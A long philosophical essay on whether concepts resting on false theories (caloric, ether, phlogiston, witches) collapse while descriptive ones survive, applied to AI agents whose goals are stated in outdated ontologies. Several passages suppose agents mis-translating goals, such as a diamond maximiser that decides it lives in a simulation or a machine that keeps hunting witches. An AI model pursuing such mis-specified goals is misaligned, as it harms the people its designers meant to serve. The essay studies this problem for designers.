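# Do concepts that presuppose a false theory collapse while descriptive ones survive?

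## The proposed criterion and what would count as testing it

When scientists replace one theory with a better one, some of the old theory's concepts disappear and others stay in use. In the late eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier and many others explained heat by caloric, a very fine fluid that was supposed to flow between the particles of a body and push them apart. Physicists later explained the same phenomena by the motion of molecules, and they dropped caloric but kept temperature. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what distinguishes the concepts that survive, mostly because they want to know how far to trust present theories. The question also matters to people whose aims depend on a concept, such as someone who wants to save souls, because they can't achieve those aims if the thing doesn't exist.

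One natural answer is that caloric had a theory in it (heat is a substance), that the theory was false, and that the concept went down with the theory. Temperature only picked out something dependable in the behaviour of bodies, for instance that a hot thing and a cold thing left in contact end up equally warm, and any later physics had to find room for that. Stated generally, the answer becomes a criterion that makes two predictions:

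- A concept with a false theory built into it collapses. People come to judge that it applies to nothing, and it drops out of the improved account of the world.
- A concept that only picks out a robust regularity survives. People go on judging that it applies to something, perhaps after some revision.

Either prediction could be true without the other. Purely descriptive concepts might sometimes disappear too, or a concept might survive after people reject the false theory it presupposed.

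### Goals stated in an outdated ontology

An agent's ontology is the set of entities, properties and categories in which it models the world, and a goal concept is a concept it uses to state a goal or value. When an agent improves its model, the new one may no longer contain the things its goal is about. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The paper's opening example is an agent taught classical physics whose goal is to hold a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent computes temperature from the movement of atoms, but its new quantum model may contain no atoms, in which case it is not obvious how to score any state of the world. Temperature is also the standard example of a concept that survives, so if the criterion is right, the agent should be able to restate its goal in the new model.

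De Blanc proposes a mechanical way out, for a simple class of models. An ontology here has a finite number of hidden states. At each time step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state, and the agent receives an observation whose probabilities depend on the current state. The old ontology $O_0$ comes with a utility function $U$, which gives a number to each old state. Nobody has given numbers to the states of the new ontology $O_1$. De Blanc therefore looks for a map $\phi$ from new states back to old ones, so that the agent can look up what each new state is worth in the old terms. The map is stochastic: for each new state $j$ it gives a probability $\phi_{ij}$ to every old state $i$, and these probabilities add up to one. The new state's utility is the average

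$$U_1(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\, U(i).$$

To choose the map, de Blanc looks for the closest possible structural match between the two models. He introduces a second map in the other direction, written $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. Translating a new state into old terms, predicting the result of an action with the old model, and translating that prediction back should give the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should hold with the models exchanged, and both models should predict the same observations. A computer program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total disagreement, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one probability distribution approximates another.

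His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, it stays where it is if it walks into an end, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five locations. The program found several local optima. In the best result from ten runs, the ends of the long corridor map to the ends of the short one, and the locations next to the ends map to their old counterparts. The middle location has no counterpart, so the map splits it between the second old location (probability 0.503) and the third (0.496). The right end keeps its utility of 1 and every other location gets 0, so the goal carries over.

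It helped that the goal was at one end. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second location from the left, the new middle location would have been worth 0.503, a value nobody chose. De Blanc observes that translating into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the initial information. That holds for the ends, but the same round trip returns the new middle location to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

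The larger gap for this question is that the method returns the best available map, however poor that map is. The probabilities for each new state must add up to one, so every new state has to count as some mixture of old states, and the method cannot return "none of these". The total disagreement also becomes infinite if the agent can enter some state in the old model and the map gives that state no counterpart, so the search always favors giving it one. An agent with a goal about caloric would therefore get a translation and act on it, if its world fitted into this format. A designer could set a level of disagreement above which an old term counts as empty, but de Blanc proposes none.

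*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) allows for the case where a valued object has no match in the agent's model. The designer describes the valued objects, for example a person by name, address and photographs, and the agent searches its learned model for matching structures. If it finds none, it fails or keeps searching. The descriptions are in effect prior assumptions about the environment, and it would help to know beforehand which of them are safe to make.

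*Ontology identification*, an entry on Eliezer Yudkowsky's website Arbital, illustrates what can go wrong when designers don't know whether a concept will survive a change of theory. Its example is an agent whose goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms. Suppose the agent's designers know about atoms but not about nuclei, and let it consider only universes in which atoms are the basic objects. When the agent meets evidence of nuclear physics, it cannot draw the common-sense conclusion that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, plus electrons. Its simplest remaining hypothesis is that the universe is made of classical atoms and contains an enormous computer simulating nuclear physics, so it tries to maximise diamond in the universe outside the simulation. According to the entry, this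 kind of problem is likely to appear early, since an agent may find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovers any new physics.

With advance warning, the designers could at least mark "carbon atom" as an assumption that the goal relies on. The agent could fall back on asking its programmers when the crisis comes, but it may have defined "programmer" in the same terms that no longer apply.

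With advance warning, the designers would also know which remedy to prepare. Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, contrasts the move from atoms to subatomic particles with an imaginary medieval machine built to end disease by eradicating witches. With atoms, some law usually connects the old category to the new one, but it is hard to imagine what would connect witches to bacteria. The diamond goal therefore needs to be translated, but the witch goal needs to be withdrawn, because a translator that always finds a counterpart would make the machine target someone.

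Demski and Garrabrant (2019) already rely on something like the criterion's claim that descriptive concepts survive. In *Embedded Agency*, they suggest that everything people value exists only in high-level models, such as those that contain tables and chairs, and that people can therefore keep their values when their knowledge of low-level physics changes radically. They concede in a footnote that they would also like to say something about radical change at the high level. Ceasing to believe in witches or souls is a change of that kind.

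### What a fair test needs

Cases like caloric and temperature cannot test the criterion, because the criterion was drawn from them. A concept may or may not contain a false theory, and it may or may not have a real regularity behind it, so there are four possible combinations. Cases like caloric and temperature tend to differ in both respects.

| | A real regularity | No real regularity |
|---|---|---|
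| A false theory | The luminiferous ether. Predicted to collapse. | Witches as the cause of disease. Predicted to collapse. |
| No false theory | Temperature. Predicted to survive. | A sister who does not exist. No prediction. |

The cases of witches and temperature cannot show on their own why some concepts collapse and others survive. Belief in disease-causing witches may have collapsed because the theory was false, or because the accusations did not track any regularity in the world. The ether separates these two explanations. Nineteenth-century physicists took it to be a mechanical medium that carried light waves, which was false, but their equations for the reflection and refraction of light were good and are still used. If concepts like this usually survive, a false theory does little damage when there is a regularity behind the concept, and the first prediction fails. If they usually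 collapse, the regularity did not protect them.

Pärnpuu gives the example of a goal to locate the sister of someone who has no sister. The ordinary concept of a sister is sound, but in this case it applies to no one. If goals of this kind fail as reliably as the witch goal, a false theory is only one cause of collapse among others. A defender of the criterion could answer that "this person has a sister" is itself the false theory. But then every concept that applies to nothing presupposes a false theory, namely that it applies to something, and the first prediction is true by definition for all such concepts.

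The person judging whether a concept collapsed or survived must not know how anyone classified it and must not go by vocabulary. Myrvold (2019), in *It would be possible to do a lengthy dialectical number on this*, points out that a word can survive a radical shift in theory or be abandoned despite continuity in theory, and asks what people would now be saying if physicists had kept the words "caloric" and "ether". Philosophers disagree about whether the ether collapsed, so the judge will need a stated standard.

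Anyone testing the criterion has to classify each concept as descriptive or as presupposing a false theory before knowing whether it survived, or at least from evidence that predates the outcome. They also have to choose the cases without regard to outcome, because a list of concepts that come readily to mind will contain many that are famous for how they ended.

### The hindsight problem

Once a concept has failed, almost anyone can find a false theory in it. People once thought tables were solid all the way through, but physics showed that they are mostly empty space. Because the word "table" survived, we can say that solidity was only a belief about tables. If the word had gone out of use, we could just as easily say that solidity was part of its meaning. Anyone who classifies concepts this way, after learning whether they survived, will never find a counterexample to the criterion.

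Stanford (2003), in *Pyrrhic Victories for Scientific Realism*, makes this complaint in a related debate. Scientific realists hold that the best current theories are at least approximately true, and their critics point to the many successful theories that scientists later rejected. The realist Stathis Psillos replies that a theory's term refers to something if that thing fits the term's "core causal description", the claims that must be true of a thing for it to play the causal role the theory gives it. By this test, "phlogiston" referred to nothing, because burning does not release a substance of the required kind. "Ether" referred to the electromagnetic field all along, because in Psillos's view the false claims about its mechanical make-up lay outside the core. Psillos's test is very close to the proposed criterion, in different terms. Stanford objects that the test invites the realist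 to choose the core "with one eye on current theories' claims about nature".

He then checks what leading scientists thought was essential while the theories were still accepted. James Clerk Maxwell insisted that energy travelling between bodies must be in a material medium. August Weismann, writing on heredity in 1892, argued that the hereditary material must differ between kinds of cell, since otherwise the cells could not have different properties. Lavoisier could hardly think about heat without assuming a special fluid. By current understanding, all three were wrong about what the causal role required.

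Suppose someone had applied the criterion at the time and taken these judgements at face value. The concept of the ether would have counted as presupposing a false theory, so it should have collapsed, but it survives on Psillos's later list of essentials. Weismann's concept of hereditary material should also have collapsed, but biologists kept it. The prediction is correct for caloric. Stanford chose these cases to make a point, so they cannot be used to estimate the criterion's error rate, but they show that expert command of a concept is not enough to sort its commitments.

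The criterion can be partly defended. Maxwell may have known what he would not give up, and been wrong only about what energy requires. If so, a survey of users' commitments could succeed where a judgement about physics failed. But such a survey would have predicted the end of the ether, and philosophers dispute whether the ether ended.

Votsis (2011), in *The Prospective Stance in Realism*, warns that if the only way to identify the successful parts of a theory is to see which parts survived, success and survival are guaranteed to coincide. The same problem arises if we judge concepts to be free of false presuppositions only by whether they survived. To avoid this, Stanford demands "prospectively applicable" criteria, which people could have used on past theories at the time and can use on present theories. He finds none of the existing proposals satisfactory. In a companion paper, *No Refuge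 for Realism*, he argues that Philip Kitcher's proposal makes every theoretical posit idle, including those that Kitcher wants to keep. John Norton, in the chapter *Realism*, likewise sees no way to tell which elements of a theory are indispensable when someone first proposes it.

Votsis thinks that one class of parts does pass, namely equations with only the interpretation they need to yield a prediction that experiments have confirmed. Identifying that interpretation is a matter of inference, so it can be done before the next theory arrives. Fresnel's equations for the reflection and refraction of light need refractive indexes but no mechanical medium, so on this test the ether was never needed, even though Fresnel and his contemporaries seem not to have noticed. Votsis also predicts that any more successful replacement for quantum mechanics will contain a bare version of the Schrödinger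 equation, at least as a limiting case.

The forecast could fail. But an equation can survive after scientists reject its original interpretation. Stanford cites Francis Galton's law of inheritance, which assigned a quarter of an individual's hereditary material to the parental generation on each side, an eighth to the grandparental generation, and so on back. Geneticists still use the fractions as a statement about population averages, but none now thinks they describe how inheritance works. Votsis's procedure also can't be applied to "soul" or "person", because these, like most goal concepts, have no equations.

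For past cases, that leaves evidence from before the change. Cañas (2025), in *Metahistorical reasoning and philosophical disagreement*, uses the dispute over caloric as a case study and is fairly hopeful that basic standards of good history can decide between rival readings. In a related essay, Cañas asks for historical evidence that is independent of the philosophical claim under test. To meet that standard here, a researcher would collect textbooks and letters that predate the new theory, write down a rule for when a theory counts as part of a concept, and give both to someone who does not know whether the concept survived. Such a person would be hard to find for caloric or the ether. Researchers could instead classify concepts that are in use now, record the predictions and wait to see which concepts survive.

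## How a concept can presuppose a theory

To classify today's concepts and wait to see which survive, we need a rule for when a theory is part of a concept. Philosophers of language have described several ways a theory can be part of a concept, and a false theory affects the concept differently in each.

### Descriptions, assumptions and rules

A theory may supply the description that fixes what a word refers to. Raatikainen (2007), in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, suggests that "phlogiston" meant roughly "the substance emitted in combustion", and compares it with "Jack the Ripper", a name for whoever committed most of a certain series of murders. If a different person committed each murder, there was no Jack the Ripper. Similarly, "phlogiston" refers to nothing because no substance fits its description.

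On a descriptive theory of reference, a word generally refers to whatever fits the description that its users associate with it. This suits the criterion, because a false description leaves the word with nothing to refer to. But the theory predicts too many collapses. Hao points out in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that early experimenters firmly believed that an electron has a definite position and momentum at all times. Quantum mechanics contradicts this, yet physicists still believe in electrons.

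A theory can also be a background assumption of what people say. Peter Strawson's example (1950) was "The king of France is wise". Bertrand Russell had treated such sentences as false because he took them to state, in part, that there is a king. Strawson replied that the speaker presupposes that there is a king and does not state it (Cohen 2008, *Strawson*). On his view, the statement is neither true nor false if France has no king. *Presupposition* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines one sentence as presupposing another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false. Denying the first sentence therefore doesn't remove the assumption, since "The king of France is not wise" also presupposes a king.

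A sentence can also presuppose something other than the existence of an object. Before Einstein, someone who said that two distant stars exploded at the same moment assumed that the truth of this claim did not depend on how an observer was moving. Concepts can have presuppositions too. A concept presupposes a claim if the claim must be true, or nearly true, for the concept to apply to anything as its users intend.

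Yablo, in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, gives three tests for spotting presuppositions, using the sentence "I'm picking my guru up at the airport":

- A listener can object, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know you had a guru." It would be silly to object in the same way to the news about the airport.
- Someone who hopes to pick up their guru is not thereby hoping to have one.
- The assumption remains in "I don't have to pick up my guru after all."

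The test about hoping matters for goals. Wanting to save souls does not mean wanting souls to exist, so if there are none, making some would not serve the goal.

Michael Dummett's example of a concept that comes with rules of inference is "Boche", an old insult for Germans. McCullagh (2011), in *How to Use a Concept You Reject*, reports Paul Boghossian's version, in which having the concept means being willing to follow two rules:

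- From "x is German", infer "x is Boche".
- From "x is Boche", infer "x is cruel".

Robert Brandom points out that someone who thinks Germans are no crueller than anyone else cannot say that there are no Boche, because that would mean there are no Germans. They also cannot say that there are Boche who aren't cruel. They can only refuse to use the concept. "Boche" fails differently from "phlogiston", because the people it picks out exist. If a concept collapses when people judge that it applies to nothing, "Boche" has not collapsed, although decent speakers have given it up.

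Brandom advises refusing any concept that embodies an inference one does not endorse. Following this advice requires knowing which inferences a concept embodies. The concept of a table, for instance, turned out not to depend on the inference from "table" to "solid all the way through".

Whiting (2008), in *Conservatives and Racists*, argues that rules like Boghossian's cannot give the meaning of the word because they are non-conservative. Anyone who adopts them can infer "cruel" from "German", although both words were already in the language and nobody had shown that one follows from the other. The objection suggests a way to check a word, which is to connect the grounds for applying it directly to the consequences of applying it and see whether that inference is true. If people call a woman a witch because her neighbour fell ill after a quarrel, and then punish her for causing the illness,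 they are inferring her guilt from the quarrel. The problem with this inference is that it is false, not that it connects two things by means of a new word, since a doctor who infers measles from a rash, and contagion from measles, does that too.

Timothy Williamson objects that people who reject the "Boche" rules understand the insult perfectly well, so they must have the concept. McCullagh answers by separating two uses. Someone who rejects the rules cannot call Klaus a Boche, but can report that John thinks Klaus is one. Under the criterion, then, the use of "witch" in histories of witch trials is not evidence that the concept has been retained. Similarly, an agent might still describe an old goal accurately after it had stopped believing in the thing the goal was about.

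### Words that outlast their users' theories

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that many words do not depend on descriptions in this way. On Kripke's account, someone introduces a name for a thing, and others learn the name from them and pass it on. Later speakers can use the name to refer to that thing even if most of what they believe about it is wrong.

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, applied the idea to substances. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers, which its English speakers call "water", has a different, complicated chemical formula, XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the liquids apart, and a speaker on Earth might have had all the same beliefs and thoughts as one on Twin Earth. Yet according to Putnam the word already applied to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. When someone points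 to a glass and says "this liquid is called water", the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the sample, even though chemists may take a long time to find out what makes something the same liquid.

If this is right, the criterion's first prediction fails for a large class of words. People once believed that water was an element, but the concept survived this false theory because they could point to samples of water.

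Defining "water" by pointing to a glass of it also presupposes that the liquid in the glass is the same as most of what people have been calling "water". If the liquid turns out to be gin, the speaker withdraws the definition, and one of a series of what Putnam calls "fallback" conditions applies instead. So a word learned from samples still requires that most of the samples belong together. This assumption about a regularity can be true even if every theory about the regularity is false.

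Critics complain that the causal account makes it too easy for a term to refer. If "phlogiston" meant whatever causes combustion, it referred to oxygen all along, and no chemist was wrong to believe in it. Cummiskey (1992), in *Reference Failure and Scientific Realism*, concludes that a description must play some part in fixing what theoretical terms refer to. Raatikainen thinks the critics misrepresent the causal account, since Kripke always allowed that people could introduce some names purely by description, and "phlogiston" can be one of those. On either view, some words depend on a description much more than others do. A researcher could look for signs of this dependence before a theory changes, in how scientists introduced a term and settled doubtful cases.

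Many scientific terms may combine a causal link with a description, as in Psillos's test. Hao explains that it is hard to decide how detailed the description should be. With too much detail, nothing fits it, and with too little, "phlogiston" refers to oxygen again. Putnam advised giving past speakers the benefit of the doubt when they would have accepted a reasonable correction. He thought Niels Bohr's early, partly false description of the electron qualified, whereas no reasonable correction would turn phlogiston into oxygen. But Putnam didn't make clear what counts as a reasonable correction. Cummiskey would look at whether the research later proves fruitful, which nobody can know in advance.

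Hao instead ties the description to the details of the experiment. In 1774 Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas that supported breathing and burning far better than ordinary air. He thought it helped things burn by absorbing their phlogiston, so he called it "dephlogisticated air", a name that presupposes the false theory. Hao holds that Priestley was still referring to oxygen when he pointed to his jar, because his method does produce oxygen. A researcher can therefore check beforehand whether the users of a concept can reliably isolate or detect the thing they are talking about. Hao adds that their explanation of the experiment must also get some of the underlying causes right.

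Different theories of reference can lead to opposite predictions about whether a concept survives. Cohnitz (2007), in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*, examines a dispute over whether beliefs and desires exist if our everyday psychology is seriously mistaken. On David Lewis's view, a theoretical term refers only to something that comes close enough to filling the role the theory gives it, so if nothing does, there are no beliefs. William Lycan, who leans towards Putnam's account, would say that we were wrong about a lot of things but that "belief" will turn out to refer to some information-bearing inner state. We therefore can't apply the criterion to "belief" without first deciding how the word gets its referent.

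### Harmless failures

People can also say true things when a presupposition is false. Yablo imagines a monastery guest who reads "The pope slept here" on a bedpost. The inscription presupposes that there was one pope, but at the time there were two, in Rome and Avignon, and both had slept in the bed. Most readers would call the inscription true.

Yablo's explanation is that a sentence claims only what it adds to its presupposition. To find the addition, take everything the sentence implies and keep the implications that are independent of the presupposition. An implication is independent in this sense if it meets one of two conditions:

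- It is true, and could be true for the very same reason even if the presupposition were false.
- It is false, and could be false for the very same reason even if the presupposition were true.

"Some pope slept here" and "all popes slept here" both pass the test, and both are true. "The king of France is sitting in this chair" implies that someone is in the chair. The chair is empty, and could be empty even if France had a king, so the sentence makes a false claim. All that remains of "The king of France is bald" is that any French kings are bald, and all that remains of its denial is that any French kings are not bald. Both are trivially true because there are no French kings. Since the sentence and its denial no longer conflict, Yablo says that neither makes a claim, and he calls this kind of failure catastrophic.

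Yablo's test is for statements, but we can apply it to a goal by testing the statement that someone has achieved it. The medieval machine built to end disease by eradicating witches might count as successful when "the witches who cause all disease are gone". That statement implies that nobody is ill. It is false now because particular people are ill, and they could be just as ill if witches did cause disease. The aim of ending disease therefore passes the test, and the machine could keep that aim after it stopped hunting witches. For a machine whose only goal was to burn witches, the remaining statement would be "any witches have burned". This is trivially true because there are no witches, and "any witches are unburned" is trivially true for the same reason.

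The failure is harmless when the supposed thing doesn't affect which sentences count as true. Yablo thinks numbers are like this. If someone predicts that the number of cats in the yard on each day will equal the number of the day, whether they are right depends only on how many cats are there, whether or not numbers exist. The claim that the king of France is bald is different, because we would have to look at him to check it. Votsis treats the mechanical ether similarly to numbers.

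Designers could run this test before they know that a presupposition is false, by supposing that it is and seeing what would be left. They might still get it wrong, because the test depends on why implications are true or false, and a better theory may change those reasons too.

### Concepts with a fallback

Some concepts may have a second meaning in reserve. John Hawthorne and David Braddon-Mitchell independently proposed this for concepts of conscious experience. Majeed, in *A Priori Conditionals and the Conceivability of Zombies*, sets out the analysis as two conditionals about "qualia", the philosophers' term for the felt qualities of experience:

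- If the actual world contains nonphysical states of the relevant kind, "qualia" refers to them.
- If it contains none, "qualia" refers to whatever fills the relevant functional roles, such as the role that pain plays in causing people to wince and complain.

They meant this as a reply to David Chalmers, who argues that we can conceive of zombies, beings physically identical to us but without our experiences, so zombies are possible and physicalism is false. On the conditional analysis, "qualia" would refer to nonphysical states if our world contained any. We can conceive of zombies because reflection alone cannot rule out that it does, but this doesn't show that such states exist.

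The criterion depends on the second conditional. Someone who believed that pain was nonphysical, and then learned that everything is physical, would not have to conclude that nobody had ever been in pain. The concept of pain would still apply to something even though their theory was false, so they could still pursue the goal of relieving pain.

Alter argues in *On the Conditional Analysis of Phenomenal Concepts* (2007) that the strategy fails, and *Circularity in the conditional analysis of phenomenal concepts* (2013) supports the objection that the analysis does not capture what people find conceivable about zombies. Majeed defends the analysis against Alter and Chalmers. Even if the critics are right about experience, other concepts could have this structure. Putnam's "fallback" conditions for "water" are much the same idea.

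The hindsight problem applies here too, though, because it is easy to say afterwards that "ether" had a fallback and "phlogiston" had none. A fallback can explain a concept's survival only if there is evidence that its users had the fallback before they needed it.

### Core commitments and collateral beliefs

A core commitment is a presupposition that people would keep for as long as they used the concept. A collateral belief is one they hold about the thing but could give up and still use the concept. Europeans once believed that all swans were white, but when they came across black ones they still called them swans, so their belief about the color was collateral.

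Yablo's tests for presuppositions cannot make this distinction. "Alfred has still not come" presupposes that someone expected Alfred, and a listener can object that they didn't know he was coming. But as Gottlob Frege noticed, the sentence does not become false if nobody expected him. The tests show what speakers take for granted, which they may be willing to give up.

A more direct method is to describe a possible discovery in detail and ask people who use the concept whether it would show that the thing never existed or only that they had been wrong about it. Their answers may not predict how they would react to the actual discovery, as Maxwell's view of the ether suggests, and Stephen Stich dropped a small survey about the terms of mistaken theories because people agreed so little. Still, a specific scenario should be more informative than a general question about what is essential, because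 people have to decide whether to give up the concept or only the belief.

People's responses when a minor belief fails are probably better evidence. Bohr revised his own description of electrons and went on talking about electrons. Researchers could look for similar minor failures well before any change of theory and check whether users corrected the description or denied that the case was genuine. They could also study how users settle doubtful cases, but they would need to include experts. Putnam points out that most people who wear gold rings cannot tell gold from imitations and rely on experts who can, so a survey of ring wearers would miss much of what determines which things the word "gold" applies to.

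A belief that isn't part of a word's meaning can still be essential to someone's reason for caring about the thing. Suppose an alchemist collects gold because he thinks that drinking it prolongs life. When he learns that it doesn't, he will still believe that gold exists, but he will have lost his reason for collecting it. An auditor therefore has to ask what a person wants the thing for, as well as what they mean by the word.

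### Whether any concept is purely descriptive

The criterion's second prediction is about concepts that only pick out a regularity, but such concepts may not exist. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson imagined Tycho Brahe, who believed that the sun goes round the earth, watching the dawn with Johannes Kepler, who believed that the earth turns. Hanson argued that in an important sense they do not see the same thing, because Tycho sees the sun climbing and Kepler sees the horizon dropping away from it.

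Wilfrid Sellars had made a related argument about colours in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). In his example, a shop assistant sells a tie that looks green under the new electric lights but turns out to be blue when seen in the street. To report colours reliably, he has to know which lighting to trust, so even "this is green" depends on knowledge of viewing conditions. Sellars also suggested that our conception of the mind comes from a theoretical framework inherited from our culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* points out that one can doubt that this framework is a theory and still accept that any concept of a mental state assigns some properties to that state. Likewise, anyone who calls something a table assumes, for instance, that it stays where it is when nobody is looking.

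According to Raatikainen, Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend concluded from arguments like these that every term, even one for something we observe, gets its meaning entirely from its theoretical context, so there is no neutral language for comparing rival theories. If they are right, the criterion could not sort concepts into theoretical and descriptive ones. Raatikainen replies that theories can be compared as long as some terms don't get their meaning entirely from theory, and that terms like "water" and "gold" don't, because people can fix their reference by using samples. These terms still depend on some theory, since the samples have to belong together, but on much less of it.

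Descriptive concepts and concepts that presuppose a theory differ only in degree. Kepler and Tycho could both report that the gap between the sun and the horizon was widening. The report makes many assumptions, such as that the sun is the same object from one minute to the next, but it is compatible with both astronomers' theories. "The sun is moving round us" requires Tycho's theory to be true and Kepler's to be false. A concept is more descriptive, in this weaker sense, the fewer core commitments it makes about what underlies the regularity it describes, and the more of its core commitments rival theories share.

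The criterion then implies that if two concepts rest on equally good regularities, the one with more specific and disputed core commitments is more likely to collapse. Researchers can test this by ranking current concepts by risk and seeing whether those ranked riskier collapse more often.

Such rankings can only compare rival theories that somebody has thought of. In 1900, physicists who disagreed about the ether generally agreed that whether distant events happen at the same time doesn't depend on who is moving, so a ranking would have classed "simultaneous" as safe. That assumption was false, but physicists kept the concept and made it relative to an observer's motion.

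## Telling collapse from survival

It seems natural to say that the concept of simultaneity survived Einstein's theory of relativity, but someone could equally say that absolute simultaneity collapsed and a new concept took over its name. Without a way to decide between these descriptions, nobody can check the criterion's predictions.

### Conservative and radical theory change

Steven Savitt drew the standard distinction between conservative and radical theory change in 1974, during a debate about whether brain science might do away with the mind. In a conservative change, the new theory keeps the things the old one described, often with some revision. In a radical change, the new theory drops them, and people conclude that they never existed.

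The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses light to illustrate conservative change, which corresponds to retention. Physicists came to identify light with a form of electromagnetic radiation and gave up many older beliefs about it, but they never decided that light did not exist. The encyclopedia uses demons to illustrate radical change, which corresponds to collapse. People once attributed bizarre behaviour to demons, but nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit.

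Whether a word stays in use is a poor guide to whether its concept has survived because, as Myrvold pointed out, words can survive or disappear regardless of what happens to the theory. Doctors no longer talk about consumption, but they still diagnose and treat the same disease under the name tuberculosis.

W. V. O. Quine doubted that the distinction between collapse and survival matters. In *Word and Object* (1960) he considered replacing talk of mental states with talk of states of the body, and remarked that the "bodily states exist anyway; why add the others?" Someone who agrees might say that there is no pain, only certain bodily states, or that pain exists and is one of those states. The first description eliminates pain and the second explains it as something else, but Quine thought there was no real difference between them.

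Richard Rorty took a similar view, and added that we could in principle deny that there are tables, although in practice nobody does. William Ramsey thinks that Quine and Rorty conflated two kinds of change. Tümkaya (2026), in *Method Before Ontology*, replies that Quine and Rorty saw the difference and argued that it was unimportant.

Quine's view is more convincing for pain than for demons. If pain is a bodily state, that state can do most of what people expected of pain. It makes people wince, and doctors can relieve it. A doctor would do the same things whether she said pain had been explained or eliminated. But modern medicine contains nothing that could replace demons in this way, so an exorcist who wants to drive them out cannot carry on under another description. For someone with a goal, it matters whether there is a replacement for what the old concept was supposed to describe. If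 there is, it may not matter whether people call the result an explanation or an elimination.

### Partial survival

John Bickle and Patricia Churchland point out that scientists have often heavily reworked the concepts of a flawed theory and abandoned only some of them. A continuum therefore runs from complete reduction, in which the old concepts carry over smoothly into the new theory, to complete elimination, in which scientists drop them all. According to Tümkaya, Patricia and Paul Churchland prefer the name "revisionary materialism" for their view of the mind, because nobody can know beforehand how much revision will be needed.

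The continuum between collapse and survival makes the criterion harder to test. If most concepts end up in the middle, a tester who has to label each one "collapsed" or "survived" can draw the line wherever it confirms the prediction.

A concept can also fail in science even though it applies to real things. Weeds exist, but botanists have no use for the category, because it depends on which plants people don't want and cuts across the natural kinds of plant. Paul Griffiths argued in 1997 that emotion is a similar category. He divided emotions into three groups:

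- affect programs, which are automatic responses with an evolutionary basis, such as fear
- higher cognitive emotions, such as jealousy and shame, which depend more on what a person thinks
- social constructions, which depend more on culture

Griffiths thought that very different mechanisms almost certainly produce the states we call emotions, so psychologists should stop treating emotion as a single category. Edouard Machery makes the same case against the category "concept", which he thinks covers several quite different ways of storing information.

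The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two objections to calling this elimination. First, a mixed category can still be useful to scientists; otherwise, psychologists would also have to give up memory and inference. Second, a category can be unsuitable for science and still have members. The entry suggests "category dissolution" as a better name, though "category elimination" describes the proposal well enough if we remember that only the grouping is eliminated.

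People can often keep a goal unchanged when scientists abandon the category it refers to. A gardener can go on pulling up weeds even if botanists have no use for the category. A clinic that aims to reduce distressing emotions would be more affected if Griffiths is right, because a treatment that works on fear may do nothing for shame. The clinic would still have something to treat, but it might have to replace its one goal with several.

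### How much error is too much

Stephen Stich once argued that science might show that there are no beliefs. In 1991 Stich argued in *Do True Believers Exist?* that the question may not have an answer. His reasoning has four steps:

1. To eliminate beliefs is to say that the word "belief" applies to nothing, as "witch" and "phlogiston" do.
2. It isn't enough to show that our everyday psychology makes false claims about beliefs. Every current theory probably contains a few false claims, so if any error were enough, nothing that we now believe in would exist.
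3. We therefore need to know how much error is too much. If we are as lenient as William Lycan, it is hard to see why phlogiston doesn't exist too, as oxygen.
4. Only our shared, unstated understanding of reference could set the limit, and it gives no verdict on words from badly mistaken theories.

If everyday psychology is as mistaken as its critics think, it follows that "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false.

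Stich had assumed that the right theory of reference lay somewhere between the strict and lenient extremes. He changed his mind partly because of an exercise in which a person starts with a theory they think is largely correct and imagines scientists rejecting its claims one at a time, replacing each with an incompatible one. At each stage, the person asks whether the old term still referred to anything. Stich reports that most people who try this lose any clear sense of the answer once the theory is seriously wrong.

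The survey he abandoned after about a hundred responses asked about similar cases. As Cohnitz describes it, respondents read what Democritus said about atoms, or Mendel about genes, and what modern scientists say. They then said whether the earlier thinker and modern scientists were referring to the same things.

People's uncertainty and disagreement about whether an old term referred are weak evidence that there is no answer. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that words for natural kinds can refer by a causal link in one conversation and by a description in another, so Stich's respondents may have understood the question in different ways. But even if each reading has an answer, a tester couldn't settle the matter by asking people whether the old term referred.

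Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, agrees with Stich about some cases but thinks they are unusual. On his simplest model, the assumptions people make about a thing fall into three groups. "Yes" assumptions are definitely part of the word's definition, "no" assumptions are definitely not, and "perhaps" assumptions have no settled status. There are then several possible outcomes:

- If exactly one thing satisfies all the "yes" assumptions, and it also satisfies all the "perhaps" assumptions, the word refers to that thing. It would do so however people settled the doubtful assumptions, so the vagueness is harmless.
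- If nothing satisfies the "yes" assumptions, the word refers to nothing.
- If something satisfies the "yes" assumptions but not all the "perhaps" assumptions, it is indeterminate whether the word refers.
- If several things satisfy the "yes" assumptions, it may be indeterminate which of them the word refers to. Papineau's example is mass, because both rest mass and relativistic mass fit Newton's definition.

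The concept of a straight line is an indeterminate case. People used to assume that the shortest path between two points obeys Euclid's geometry, so nobody had to decide whether this was part of what "straight" meant. Then physicists discovered that this is false in physical space. They could have said that there are no straight lines, or that straight lines are not Euclidean, and nothing in the earlier use of the word made either answer correct.

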